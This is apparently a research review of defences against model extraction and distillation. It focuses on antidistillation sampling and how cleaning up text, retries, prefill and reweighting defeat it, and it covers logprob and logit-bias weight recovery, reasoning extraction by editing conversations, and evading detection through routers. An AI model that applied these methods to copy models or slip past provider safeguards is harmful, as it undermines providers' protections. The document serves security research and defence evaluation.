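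*LDL* (2022), which proposes a defence specifically against label-based attacks, acknowledges that MemGuard and the related AttriGuard do not stop these attacks. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, changed another assumption, the definition of success. Earlier evaluations mostly averaged leakage over all records, but a low average can hide a few people whose membership is easy to establish. When they measured leakage for the most vulnerable records with stronger attacks, five defences leaked about ten times more than previous evaluations suggested. None of the five was competitive with differentially private training tuned for high accuracy.

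### Searching for adversarial examples

Some attackers search for adversarial examples by making small changes to an input and watching the score. Random noise on the scores disrupts this search because the effect of one change may be much smaller than the noise. If a change lowers the score by 0.001 and the noise has a typical size of 0.01, the attacker learns almost nothing from one query. But if the noise is fresh each time, averaging n responses shrinks it by a factor of √n, so 400 repeated queries reduce it to 0.0005. The defence then depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Athalye and colleagues used the same kind of averaging against randomised defences.

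Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, replaced the noise with a deliberate distortion. Their defence adjusts the classifier's scores after they are produced, so that steps in the wrong direction look like progress to the attacker. It leaves predicted labels almost unchanged, and they reported good results against several attacks that use scores to guide their search. Random logit scaling, proposed in 2026, multiplies the raw scores behind the probabilities by a random factor. If the same positive factor applies to every class, the order of the classes doesn't change, so the predicted label stays the same.

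Like reverse sigmoid and MemGuard, these defences leave a gap because some searches need only the label. One such attack, HopSkipJump, starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original photograph, staying just on the wrong side of the boundary between classes. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used it to estimate how far a record lies from that boundary. With about 2,500 queries per image on CIFAR-10, their membership attack was as accurate as one based on a white-box search. This suggests that labels alone can guide a search very well when the attacker can make thousands of queries, but the evidence is indirect because they measured membership inference, not how often the search fooled a defended classifier.

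A provider that caps queries tightly might still benefit from altering its classifier's scores. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubted that such caps would work, because an attacker can open several accounts.

The table lists each defence's assumptions and the change that mattered most. The last two rows are based on how the defences work rather than on a measured failure.

| Defence | Assumed output channel | Assumed attacker knowledge | Change that altered the verdict |
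|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse sigmoid | Scores for every class | Architecture; in later tests, the defence too | Training on labels raised the copy's agreement from 40% to 78% |
| Prediction poisoning | Scores for every class | No knowledge of the classifier's training data | Stronger perturbation ruined the classifier before it ruined the copies |
| Adaptive misinformation | Scores for every class | Few images like the training data | Suitable images cut the added error on CIFAR-100 from 16.7 to 6.3 points |
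| GRAD² | Scores for every class | Images either like or unlike the training data | Training on labels preserved accuracy under strong perturbation; untested with suitable images |
| MemGuard | Scores for every class | Attack tuned without the defence | Using labels raised accuracy on Texas from 50.0% to 80.3% |
| Random noise on scores | Scores for every class | No allowance for the noise | Repeated queries average out fresh noise |
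| Adversarial Attack on Attackers | Scores for every class | A standard search by score | A search by label avoids the altered scores |

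## What would a complete statement of the attacker contain?

The verdicts on classifier defences changed when the attacker kept only the labels, had more suitable images or repeated queries. Libon and colleagues want researchers who defend language models against distillation to specify such conditions in advance. They write the threat model as a tuple (Q, D, P). Q is the query budget, the total number of calls the attacker may make to the teacher model. D is the data budget, the number of distinct prompts the attacker has. P is the interface profile, a written description of the input channels, provider-side processing and output channels through which the attacker interacts with the model.

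Q and D therefore cover the attacker's resources, and P covers access. The framework assumes that every attacker's goal is to train a good student, and the tuple has no entry for what the attacker knows about the defence.

### What counts against the budget

Only prompts and calls to the teacher count towards the attacker's budget. Work on the attacker's own machines does not, including cleaning up the responses, discarding bad ones and training the student. Libon and colleagues chose this rule because a provider can restrict calls but can't control what happens to a response afterwards. A robustness claim that uses this budget has to hold against an attacker who cleans the text, even if the defence's author never tried cleaning it.

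Taken literally, a rule that leaves local computing uncounted would let the attacker train a comparable model from scratch and ignore the teacher. The rule makes sense for work that takes much less computing, such as filtering text or fine-tuning a small student.

In practice, money, usage quotas, monitoring and account bans all limit Q, and these limits change. For example, Anthropic raised rate limits across its API in June 2026 (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Attackers also work around the limits. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek sent queries through disguised third-party routers to avoid detection.

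Q counts calls, not tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured the two separately because most providers charge by the token but cap the number of calls in a given period.

### Why Q and D need separate numbers

Research on copying language models usually gives a single query budget and assumes that the attacker sends each prompt once. But prompts and calls have very different costs. At the price of $20 per million output tokens given in Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a 2,000-token response costs about 4 cents, and asking the same question again costs another 4 cents. A new maths problem with a reliable answer costs far more if a person has to write it.

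Suppose an attacker has 100 maths problems and knows the answers, so D = 100. Each time the defended teacher attempts a problem, it solves it with probability 0.7, and the attempts are independent.

| Query budget | What the attacker can do | Problems solved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Q = 50 | Choose which half of the problems to send | 35 |
| Q = 100 | Send every problem once, or send fewer and retry the failures | 70 |
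| Q = 143 | Retry every problem until the teacher solves it | 100 |

When Q = D, sending each of the 100 problems once produces about 70 correct responses and 30 wrong ones. The attacker could instead take only 70 problems and retry each until the answer is right, but this also takes about 100 calls and yields 70 correct responses. Retrying therefore gains little over discarding the wrong responses.

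When Q is greater than D, the attacker can retry the problems that were answered incorrectly. Each problem takes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, calls on average, so about 143 calls solve all 100. Further calls would give the attacker several correct solutions to the same problem. Real problems vary in difficulty, so retries would help less with the hardest ones than this example suggests.

When Q is less than D, the attacker has to choose which problems to send to the teacher, and free local computing helps. The attacker can first run the student on all 100 problems, then send only those it gets wrong. If the student already solves 50, a budget of 50 calls covers the rest. Libon and colleagues did not test this case.

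D may not firmly limit the attacker, who can generate more prompts, as QEDKS does. If the framework treats local computing as free, the attacker could run a model on their own machine to write new prompts for free. A robustness claim should therefore specify whether D includes generated prompts.

### Input channels

The interface profile starts with everything the attacker can send. Besides the prompt, this may include a system prompt, which holds standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Some providers hide it and others let the customer write it. In May 2026 Anthropic began letting customers add system messages partway through a conversation with Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, also accepts them. Providers can also use the system prompt for defence. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming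 tool, which showed that the API was adding fabricated tool definitions to the system prompt.

Sampling settings control how the model picks each token. For example, a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Claude Opus 4.8 rejects any temperature other than the default, and Anthropic warned in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 5.5 may do the same. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted other values in November.

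On models that support prefill, the user can fix the first words of the response by ending the request with a partial message in the assistant's role. Anthropic explains that the response continues from there. In October 2025 Anthropic still recommended prefill for skipping preambles or enforcing a format. It withdrew the feature with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and requests that use it on Claude Fable 5, released in June, return an error. DeepSeek still offered prefill in beta when Libon and colleagues wrote their paper.

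An attacker may also be able to hold a conversation over several turns and edit the earlier ones. Claude's API returns its reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's program sends back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* reports that attackers found they could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by changing the conversation before the block. The API now checks for such changes, but whether it blocks them depends on the model and the account. On Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models, accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 get an error by default, while older accounts can still make the edits. On Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, all accounts get the error. Two customers using Opus 5.5 on the same day can therefore have different interface profiles.

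### Provider-side processing

After the defence has altered the model's output, the provider's safety filters may remove parts of it or block it before the attacker sees it. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction" on Claude Fable 5, for requests that break its rules against reverse engineering or duplicating outputs. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for these refusals even when the model produces no text. They also count towards the customer's rate limit, so a blocked attempt uses part of the attacker's budget.

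Providers also limit the length of responses. The limit for most recent Claude models is 128,000 tokens, but since March 2026 batch requests to Claude Opus 4.6 have been able to return up to 300,000. An attacker can therefore collect more than twice as much training text with the same number of calls.

Summaries of reasoning matter more for distillation. When Anthropic released the first Claude 4 models in May 2025, it returned a summary of their reasoning by default and encrypted the full version. Claude Fable 5 never returns its raw reasoning, and by default neither it nor Claude Opus 5.5 returns a summary. OpenAI returns only summaries for its o-series reasoning models. Libon and colleagues note that providers use summaries partly to reduce delays, but argue that a threat model should describe the effect on the attacker, whatever the provider intended.

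### Output channels

The attacker always receives some text. An API may also return tool calls, which are requests to run a search or a program. Anthropic treats the notes that Claude Opus 5.5 writes between tool calls as part of its thinking and omits their text by default.

Some interfaces also return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to candidate tokens. They help a student in the same way as a classifier's scores do. Carlini and colleagues used logprobs to recover some of a model's parameters.

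Their attack relies on the last step in a language model, which multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix to produce a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand, so the scores can vary in only h independent ways. An attacker who collects more than h complete lists of scores can find h by counting those ways, and can then reconstruct the matrix, except for a change of coordinates that the attacker cannot determine from the scores.

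OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, but it accepted a logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen amount to a token's raw score. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a reference token. They compared the logprobs, corrected for the bias, and repeated this until they had every score. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the full matrices of two small models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

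OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. In June 2026 Libon and colleagues reported that few deployed models still exposed logprobs.

The attack was ten times cheaper when the attacker could use both logprobs and logit bias, so Carlini and colleagues suggested banning the combination. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining logprobs with a setting that repeated the prompt in the response. Anthropic did not allow prefill with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers. Libon and colleagues describe each part of the interface as an independent choice by the provider, but these cases suggest that a profile should also say which features the attacker can combine.

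### Choosing the attacker

Libon and colleagues offer three principles for choosing the values. Budgets should reflect what a real attacker could afford, compared with the attacker's next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch. The size of a benchmark does not indicate what that budget would be. If training from scratch would cost $1 million, an attacker paying 4 cents per response could collect 25 million responses for the same money. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to its rivals, about 3,000 times the number used in the test of antidistillation sampling (ADS).

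They also suggest a smaller figure, the matched-utility budget. If a defence makes the teacher wrong more often, honest users have to ask again, and an attacker has no reason to make fewer calls than honest users do. The budget is therefore D times the average number of calls needed to get a correct answer, or 143 in the example above. This works best as a minimum, since a well-funded attacker could afford far more. It also assumes that users can recognise a wrong answer, which is easier with code they can test than with advice.

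The interface profile should match the API where the provider will deploy the defence, and researchers should retest the defence when that API changes. Anthropic changed its interface so often in 2026 that a profile could be out of date before a paper is published. Authors can reduce this problem by naming the provider, model, account type and date.

Finally, a paper that proposes a defence should report results for several attackers. This takes a lot of work, because each extra test may require new responses from the teacher and another trained student. Libon and colleagues kept D fixed and changed only one feature of the interface, arguing that each further combination would need its own study.

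### The claim behind antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues (2025) claim in their abstract that ADS makes reasoning traces "significantly less effective for distillation" while preserving the model's usefulness, and in their conclusion that it is "effective in blocking such attacks". They describe the threat model in one clause, as a student training on data from a teacher. They specify the models, benchmarks and training settings, but not the number of prompts, the number of calls or the interface.

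Libon and colleagues reconstructed the missing details for the test on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Written out in full, the claim would read roughly as follows:

> The teacher is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the student is Llama-3.2-3B. The attacker has 5,231 GSM8K problems (D = 5,231) and sends each one once (Q = 5,231). The attacker receives the full reasoning trace and answer as text, without logprobs, and cannot prefill the response or use any input channel except the prompt. The provider does not filter, shorten or summarise the response, and the attacker trains the student on all of the text without cleaning it. Under these conditions, ADS can reduce the student's accuracy by about 40% while lowering the teacher's by about 20 percentage points, to 70%.

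A provider can check whether this version applies to its own API. It would not apply to Claude Fable 5, for example, because that model never returns its full reasoning trace.

The (Q, D, P) framework cannot express the condition that the attacker does not clean the text, because it places no limit on local work. A threat model that stated only the two budgets and the text-only interface would have extended the robustness claim to attackers who clean the text, against whom ADS had not been tested.

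## Does the verdict on a single defence change with the assumed attacker?

Libon and colleagues tested their framework on antidistillation sampling (ADS). They kept the defence, models and prompts fixed and changed what the attacker did. The attacker first cleaned up the teacher's text, then made more calls, then used prefill as well. By the end, the student was almost as accurate as one trained on responses without ADS.

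### How ADS chooses a token

To write each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the provider's software draws one at random according to those probabilities. ADS changes the probabilities just before the draw, making tokens likely to harm a student model more probable and tokens likely to help it less probable.

The defender has to estimate this harm without knowing which student the attacker will train. Savani and colleagues use a proxy student, a smaller model that stands in for the unknown one. They set aside 30% of the training problems, have the teacher write solutions to them, and measure how badly the proxy predicts those solutions. This is the loss, ℓ, and a lower loss means a better proxy.

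Suppose the proxy now trains on a single token x from the teacher. Its parameters θ move a small step, of size η, in the direction that makes x more probable:

θ⁺ = θ + η · ∇ log p(x; θ)

The harm done by x is the resulting rise in the loss:

Δ(x) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ)

Calculating this directly would take far too long. To write a single token with a vocabulary of 100,000, the defender would have to make 100,000 trial updates and measure the loss on all the held-out solutions after each one.

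Savani and colleagues found a shortcut for estimating how the proxy's loss changes when the proxy learns a token x. For a small step, the loss rises by roughly η times the inner product of the loss gradient, g = ∇ℓ(θ), which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the direction that makes x more probable. An inner product measures how far two directions agree, and its value doesn't depend on their order. The defender can therefore estimate the change in loss from how the probability of x changes when the proxy moves along g. Because g is the same for every token, the defender computes it once, in advance.

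In practice, the defender keeps two copies of the proxy. One has moved slightly along g, which makes it slightly worse at the task, and the other has moved the opposite way, which makes it slightly better. The penalty for each token compares the two copies:

Δ̂(x) = [ log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ − εg) ] / 2ε

Here ε is the size of the move. The formula is a finite difference, which estimates a rate of change from two nearby points. The penalty is positive when the worse copy assigns x a higher probability than the better copy does, because training on x would push a student towards the worse copy. Running each copy once gives the penalties for the whole vocabulary.

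ADS then draws the next token with probabilities proportional to

exp( log p_T(x) / τ + λ · Δ̂(x) )

where p_T(x) is the teacher's own probability for x and τ is the temperature. The provider sets λ, the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the penalty disappears and the teacher samples as usual.

The table shows an invented example with three candidate tokens and a temperature of 1. The penalties are the same in both cases, but one teacher spreads its probability across the tokens and the other puts most of it on one.

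| Token | λ · Δ̂ | Unsure teacher, before and after ADS | Confident teacher, before and after ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 70% → 47% | 98% → 94% |
| B | 0 | 25% → 28% | 1.5% → 2.4% |
| C | 1.5 | 5% → 25% | 0.5% → 3.5% |

The unsure teacher now writes the harmful token C a quarter of the time, while the confident teacher still almost always writes A. ADS therefore has the most effect where the teacher has several plausible continuations, which explains why prefill weakens it.

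The defence also increases computing time, because every token requires two runs of the proxy as well as one run of the teacher. Savani and colleagues chose a proxy about half the teacher's size, which roughly doubled the computing time needed to generate a response.

### The original results

Savani and colleagues presented ADS in the main track of the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). In their clearest result on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a mild setting lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%. For comparison, they made the teacher's text noisier by raising the temperature instead. When this lowered the teacher's accuracy by the same one point, the student's accuracy did not fall.

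Stronger settings did more damage. When ADS had reduced the teacher's accuracy to 70%, the student was less accurate than before any distillation. Raising the temperature did the same to the student only when the teacher's accuracy was down to 20%.

Savani and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well. They shuffled the penalties among the tokens and flipped their signs at random, which kept the amount of disturbance but destroyed the information about which tokens were harmful. They concluded from the comparison that this information mattered. The proxy and the student came from different model families, Qwen and Llama, so the harm carried over to a model the defence had not used. However, the defender knew exactly which skill the attacker wanted to copy, because the held-out problems came from the same collection as the attacker's prompts. A real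 provider might not know this.

Libon and colleagues put the student's loss of accuracy at about 40% when the teacher's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. They don't specify whether the 40% is in percentage points or is a relative fall. Starting from 65%, the student would drop to 25% under the first reading and 39% under the second.

The "40%" is most likely a fall of 40 percentage points, because that reading fits the other published numbers better. Savani and colleagues' conference slides give the normal gain from distillation as 30%. If that means points, the student's accuracy before distillation was about 35%. Both groups report that ADS pushed the student below this starting level when the teacher was at 70%, which fits a final student accuracy of 25% but not 39%. The slides also show the student losing 30% when the teacher loses 15%, and a loss of about 40 points would continue that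 trend.

Zico Kolter, who developed ADS with Savani and colleagues, described the method more cautiously in an April 2025 talk than the paper's conclusion does. He called it "not a practical approach yet" and said he was sure that people could get round it by filtering the text or sampling afterwards. Libon and colleagues later tested attacks of this kind.

### The new tests

Libon and colleagues copied the original set-up closely so that they could compare results directly. The teacher was again DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the student Llama-3.2-3B and the proxy Qwen2.5-3B, all small models. The attacker had 5,231 GSM8K problems, the 70% of the training set that the defender had not held out.

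Libon and colleagues concentrated on settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy, on the grounds that customers would not accept a worse model. They tested five values of λ in this range, from 0.0553 to 0.107. Teacher accuracy is a safer basis than λ for comparing these results with the original ones, because the two papers' λ scales differ. Savani and colleagues print a response from a teacher with 70.8% accuracy at λ = 0.00357, about a thirtieth of the value at which Libon and colleagues place the 70% boundary. Libon and colleagues attribute the difference in scale to the data points that each group used to fit its graphs.

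Both groups scored the student by letting it write freely, then adding the opening of a final answer and letting it write 32 more tokens. A student that had learned to ramble could therefore still get credit for a correct answer.

The study, a workshop paper, covers one defence, one set of problems and one student. Libon and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether small, plausible changes to the attacker could reverse the conclusion about ADS, not to find the strongest possible attack. Testing one defence is enough for that purpose, but it can't establish how other defences would respond or how ADS would perform on a model the size of Claude. Other groups have tested ADS differently. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, used a student that gives more weight to the most useful responses, and *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*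 (2026) used smaller Qwen models and further training with reinforcement learning.

### Cleaning up the text

ADS leaves obvious marks on the teacher's responses. Irrelevant words appear at the start and at paragraph breaks, and many responses end in long runs of repetition. In one example from Libon and colleagues, the teacher correctly works out how many tennis balls a player missed, remarks on the warm winter in Wisconsin, and then repeats a meaningless Chinese phrase line after line. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model becomes more and more likely to produce it again, and the repetition often continues until the response reaches the length limit.

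The attacker in the first test made one call per problem, so Q = D = 5,231, and deleted the repeated passages before training the student. This required no extra calls and no knowledge of how ADS works. At all five settings, it raised the student's accuracy well above the level Savani and colleagues had reported. Distillation on the cleaned responses improved the student at every setting, including the stronger ones, where the uncleaned responses had made it worse.

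The clean-up helps because the student learns to predict every token in a response. If a short, correct solution precedes hundreds of tokens of nonsense, most of the training is on the nonsense. Removing it leaves the solution, which is often sound.

Libon and colleagues compared several other kinds of clean-up. The best one removed repetition and also used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to pick out noisy tokens for deletion. GPT-4o mini could only delete text, so it could not add knowledge of its own. After this clean-up, the student lost roughly one point of accuracy for each point the teacher lost, so ADS no longer hurt the attacker more than the customer. The clean-up is not really local, since it sends the text to another company's model, but the framework counts only calls to the teacher.

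Not every clean-up worked. Filtering out tokens to which the student assigned low probability gave worse results than deleting repetition alone. Discarding every response with a wrong final answer helped only slightly, which suggests that wrong answers were not the main source of harm.

They also let the attacker divide the 5,231 calls differently, by retrying problems the teacher had got wrong and leaving others out. This made little difference once the attacker had deleted the repetition. With a fixed number of calls, each retry leaves the attacker with one fewer response to the other problems.

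None of this changes the threat model of the original test. The attacker has the same problems, the same number of calls and the same interface, and does something anyone who opened the file of responses would think of. The result is evidence that Savani and colleagues tested ADS against a weak attack, but not that the missing threat model misled anyone, because a paper that stated Q, D and P in full could have contained the same weak test.

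The clean-up also raises doubt about the teacher's usefulness, the other half of the trade-off. Accuracy counts only the final answer, so the tennis response scores as a full success, though a customer who wanted to read the reasoning would disagree. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports similar damage in ADS responses, including reasoning that switches language partway through, and recommends judging fluency as well as accuracy.

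### Making more calls

In the next test, the clean-up stayed in place and the attacker had the same 5,231 problems, but could make up to 20,924 calls, four times as many as before. The attacker retried each wrongly answered problem up to twice before moving on, and started another round of retries if calls remained after the last problem.

The student's accuracy rose steadily with the number of calls. At the three weakest settings, making twice as many calls as there were problems was enough for the student to become almost as accurate as it would have been without ADS, but the stronger settings required more calls.

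Extra calls let the attacker reach problems that it would miss at smaller budgets, where retries use up too many of the calls, and they let it replace more bad responses with good ones. With at least three times as many calls as problems, the attacker sent every problem at least once and used all the remaining calls for retries. Retries work because ADS chooses tokens partly at random, so the teacher may produce nonsense on one attempt but not on the next. Most of the wrong answers that retries could fix disappeared within two attempts. At λ = 0.182, well outside the range that Libon and colleagues considered useful to customers, the teacher did so badly that retries made almost no difference.

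A larger budget might help any student, even one whose teacher has no defence, so Libon and colleagues ran the same retries on a teacher without ADS. The student's accuracy hardly changed, so the extra calls had been repairing damage done by ADS.

These budgets are small by commercial standards. If all 20,924 responses ran to the limit of 1,024 tokens, the attacker would collect about 21 million tokens, which would cost about $430 at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million. The attacker does need to know the right answers to decide what to retry. GSM8K includes them, but someone copying a model's legal advice or prose style would have no list of right answers to check against.

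In Libon and colleagues' results, the student's accuracy depends on Q, the number of calls the attacker makes, even with the clean-up and λ held constant. A single figure for the harm to the student therefore means little unless the paper says how many calls the attacker made. However, Libon and colleagues overstate the effect of Q when they conclude that changing it alone can turn a 40% loss of student accuracy into a loss of a few per cent. The 40% loss comes from the strongest setting of λ in the range and an attacker who did no clean-up, while the near-complete recovery at twice the calls comes from the weakest settings after a clean-up.

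### A budget based on ordinary customers

If the result depends on Q, someone has to choose its value. Savani and colleagues used one call per problem, which is a convention in benchmark testing. Libon and colleagues instead propose the matched-utility budget, which allows the attacker as many calls as honest customers would need to get a correct answer to every problem.

If ADS reduces the teacher's accuracy to 70% and every problem is equally hard, a right answer takes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, attempts on average, so getting one for each of 5,231 problems takes about 7,470 calls.

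Real problems differ in difficulty, which raises the figure even if the average accuracy stays at 70%. A problem that the teacher solves with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average. Lowering p from 0.2 to 0.1 adds five attempts, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 saves only 0.14 of an attempt, so the hard problems add more attempts than the easy ones save. In each row of the table below, the teacher's average accuracy is 70%.

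| Chance of solving a problem in one attempt | Average attempts per problem | Matched-utility budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every problem | 1.43 | 7,470 |
| 1.0 for half, 0.4 for half | 1.75 | 9,150 |
| 0.9 for three-quarters, 0.1 for a quarter | 3.33 | 17,440 |

The figure in the last row is more than three times the number of problems, although an ordinary accuracy test would give the same 70% in every case. If a paper reports only the teacher's accuracy, readers cannot calculate this budget.

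The problems in the experiment certainly varied in difficulty. If the teacher had a 70% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, practically none of the 5,231 would remain unsolved after 16 attempts. Some did, though fewer than 10% at any setting in the range. Libon and colleagues left these problems out of the average, so their figure underestimates the budget as they define it. Leaving them out seems reasonable, because a customer who has failed 16 times will probably give up, and a problem that the teacher can never solve would make the average infinite.

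At the stronger settings, the matched-utility budget restored almost all of the student's accuracy and did better than several of the fixed budgets. This result is less secure than the results for the fixed budgets, because Libon and colleagues estimated it by interpolating between budgets at which they had trained students.

Raising λ damages each response more, but it also makes customers ask more often, so the attacker in the test is allowed more calls. A defence can therefore do well by this measure only if it harms the student in ways that retries don't repair.

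### Fixing the first word

Finally, Libon and colleagues changed the interface by letting the attacker prefill every response with the same ordinary first word. They kept the clean-up and the retries, and repeated the test at each budget from D to 4D.

Prefill added about 5 percentage points to the student's accuracy at every budget. With the larger budgets, the student came close to the accuracy it would have had without ADS, now at all five settings rather than only the weakest.

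The reason is how ADS picks tokens. Entropy measures how widely a model's probabilities are spread over the possible next tokens. In the example with tokens A, B and C, the unsure teacher's entropy is about 1.08 bits and the confident teacher's is about 0.16, and the same penalties changed the unsure teacher's choices much more. Libon and colleagues also found that in real responses, the higher the teacher's entropy at a given point, the more often ADS changed which token was most likely.

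The start of a response is especially vulnerable because ADS often puts an irrelevant word there, and the teacher has to continue from it. When the attacker prefills a sensible opening instead, the teacher's entropy falls at later points too. Libon and colleagues measured lower median entropy with prefill at every value of λ. ADS then changed fewer tokens, and the teacher wrote cleaner responses and gave more correct answers.

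Prefill changed the number of wrong answers most at moderate and strong settings. At the weakest setting, most responses were already fairly clean. Libon and colleagues suggest that any other input that lowers the teacher's entropy, such as a lower temperature or an earlier turn of conversation, would weaken ADS similarly, but they tested only prefill.

The description of ADS as "neutralized" by a single word gives prefill too much credit. Prefill alone added about 5 points to the student's accuracy, and the student recovered fully only when the attacker also cleaned the text and made extra calls. Still, the result matters to a provider choosing a defence, because the same version of ADS would protect DeepSeek, which offered prefill at the time, less well than Anthropic, which had withdrawn it. Neither company could have learned this from the original paper, which does not mention prefill.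 Removing prefill would not have been enough to protect the teacher at the three weakest settings, where cleaning the text and doubling the number of calls had already restored nearly all of the student's accuracy.

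## What can a stated threat model still leave out?

Libon and colleagues write that a query budget, a data budget and an interface profile "fully specify a threat model". Two other studies from 2026 suggest that these aren't enough. In both, the attacker collects one response per prompt, as in the original test of ADS, but uses the responses differently. Allouah and colleagues had the student learn more from the better responses. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* kept training the student after distillation had ended. Each step changed how well ADS appeared to work, but neither needs an extra call, prompt or interface feature, so the two budgets and the interface profile stay the same.

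### Learning more from the better responses

Allouah and colleagues describe distillation as a game in which the provider first chooses how to alter the teacher's responses, and the attacker then chooses how much the student should learn from each one. A value function, v, scores how much a response would help the student. The provider tries to keep the average value low, and the attacker tries to raise it.

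The provider's fidelity budget, ε, limits how far the defended responses may depart from normal ones, because customers still have to find them useful. The attacker's adaptation budget, ρ, limits how far the mix of responses the student learns from may depart from the mix the teacher returned. Both budgets use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. If ρ = 0, the attacker is passive and gives every response equal weight.

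Let p₀ be the teacher's normal distribution of responses to a prompt, p the defended distribution, and q the distribution the student effectively learns from. The game is then

min over p with KL(p ‖ p₀) ≤ ε of [ max over q with KL(q ‖ p) ≤ ρ of the average of v under q ]

Allouah and colleagues proved that the attacker's best reply to a given defence is to multiply the probability of each response y by an exponential of its value:

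q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp( η · v(y) )

The number η controls how selective the attacker is, and a larger adaptation budget ρ allows a larger η. For example, suppose the teacher returns three kinds of response equally often. Clean solutions have a value of 4, solutions mixed with nonsense 2, and pure nonsense 0. A passive attacker gives each kind a third of the weight. With η = 0.5, the weights become 67%, 24% and 9%, which uses a budget of about 0.27.

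The provider's best reply to a given student has the same form with the sign reversed:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp( −λ · v(y) )

Putting this into the attacker's formula shows that reweighting can remove the defence's effect entirely if both sides use the same values and η = λ. The exponentials then cancel, and the student learns from the teacher's normal distribution. A real attacker with one response per problem can't remove all of it, because no weighting will recover a good response that the teacher never wrote. But if the defence only makes good responses rarer, an attacker who can recognise them can undo part of its effect.

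ADS approximates the provider's best reply when v measures how much a training step on the response would reduce the proxy student's loss. Allouah and colleagues also derived a cheaper defence, product of experts (PoE), from a simpler measure of value. It scores a response by how much more probable the teacher finds it than the proxy does, on the reasoning that such responses contain what the student has yet to learn. The defended teacher then draws each token with probabilities proportional to

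p_T(x)^(1−γ) · p_S(x)^γ

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the proxy's probabilities for token x, and γ sets the strength. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 80% and 20%, and the proxy gives them 40% and 60%. At γ = 0.65, the defended teacher gives them 56% and 44%. PoE needs no gradients and runs the proxy once per token, whereas ADS runs it twice.

The experiments used the same teacher, proxy and student models as the original ADS paper, on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder collection of competition problems. The table gives the average accuracy over three training runs, with PoE and ADS set so that the teacher's accuracy is similar under both.

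| Problems | Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1.00× |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.93× |
| GSM8K | PoE | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.64× |
| MATH | None | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1.00× |
| MATH | ADS | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.85× |
| MATH | PoE | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.33× |

Against ADS, reweighting raised the student's accuracy by 50% in relative terms on both GSM8K and MATH. The absolute gain was 17 percentage points on GSM8K but only 4.5 on MATH, where the student was weak even without a defence. Reweighting undid roughly three-quarters of the damage in both cases. The relative gains against PoE were smaller, at 26% and 44%. Reweighting made almost no difference when the teacher had no defence, so the gains came from repairing the defence's damage rather than from improving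 training in general.

The ranking of the two defences also changed. On GSM8K, ADS looks better than PoE by five points against a passive student, but PoE leads by two against an adaptive one, a gap about the size of the uncertainty between training runs. Allouah and colleagues, who have an interest in PoE, don't claim that it is stronger everywhere. They argue for it more on speed and the quality of the reasoning. PoE made generation on GSM8K take 1.64 times as long, compared with 2.93 times for ADS. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade how easily a reader could check each response, and more of the PoE responses scored highly. The MATH results are weaker evidence about the ranking, because the passive student's accuracy against PoE varied widely between runs.

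The comparison with the teacher's losses counts against ADS more than the ranking does. On GSM8K, the defence lowered the accuracy of both the teacher and the adaptive student by about five points, so a provider using it would harm its customers about as much as it harmed the attacker.

Allouah and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could do as well by discarding any response that contained characters from an unexpected script or a token repeated more than eight times in a row. This filter raised the passive student's accuracy against ADS by 2.6 points, but reweighting without any filter scored nearly 16 points higher than filtering did. Libon and colleagues had gained far more from removing repetition, probably because they kept the rest of the response.

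This attacker used only reweighting. It did not choose prompts, make extra calls or edit text, so Allouah and colleagues describe the recovered accuracy as a lower bound on what a more capable attacker could achieve.

### Training the student after distillation

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not need a teacher. The student writes many answers to problems whose solutions a program can check, and training makes the correct answers more probable. Developers of reasoning models commonly use RL after distillation. The Oxford paper *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* therefore argues that an attacker who wants the best possible model would use it too. Earlier studies had measured the student as soon as distillation ended.

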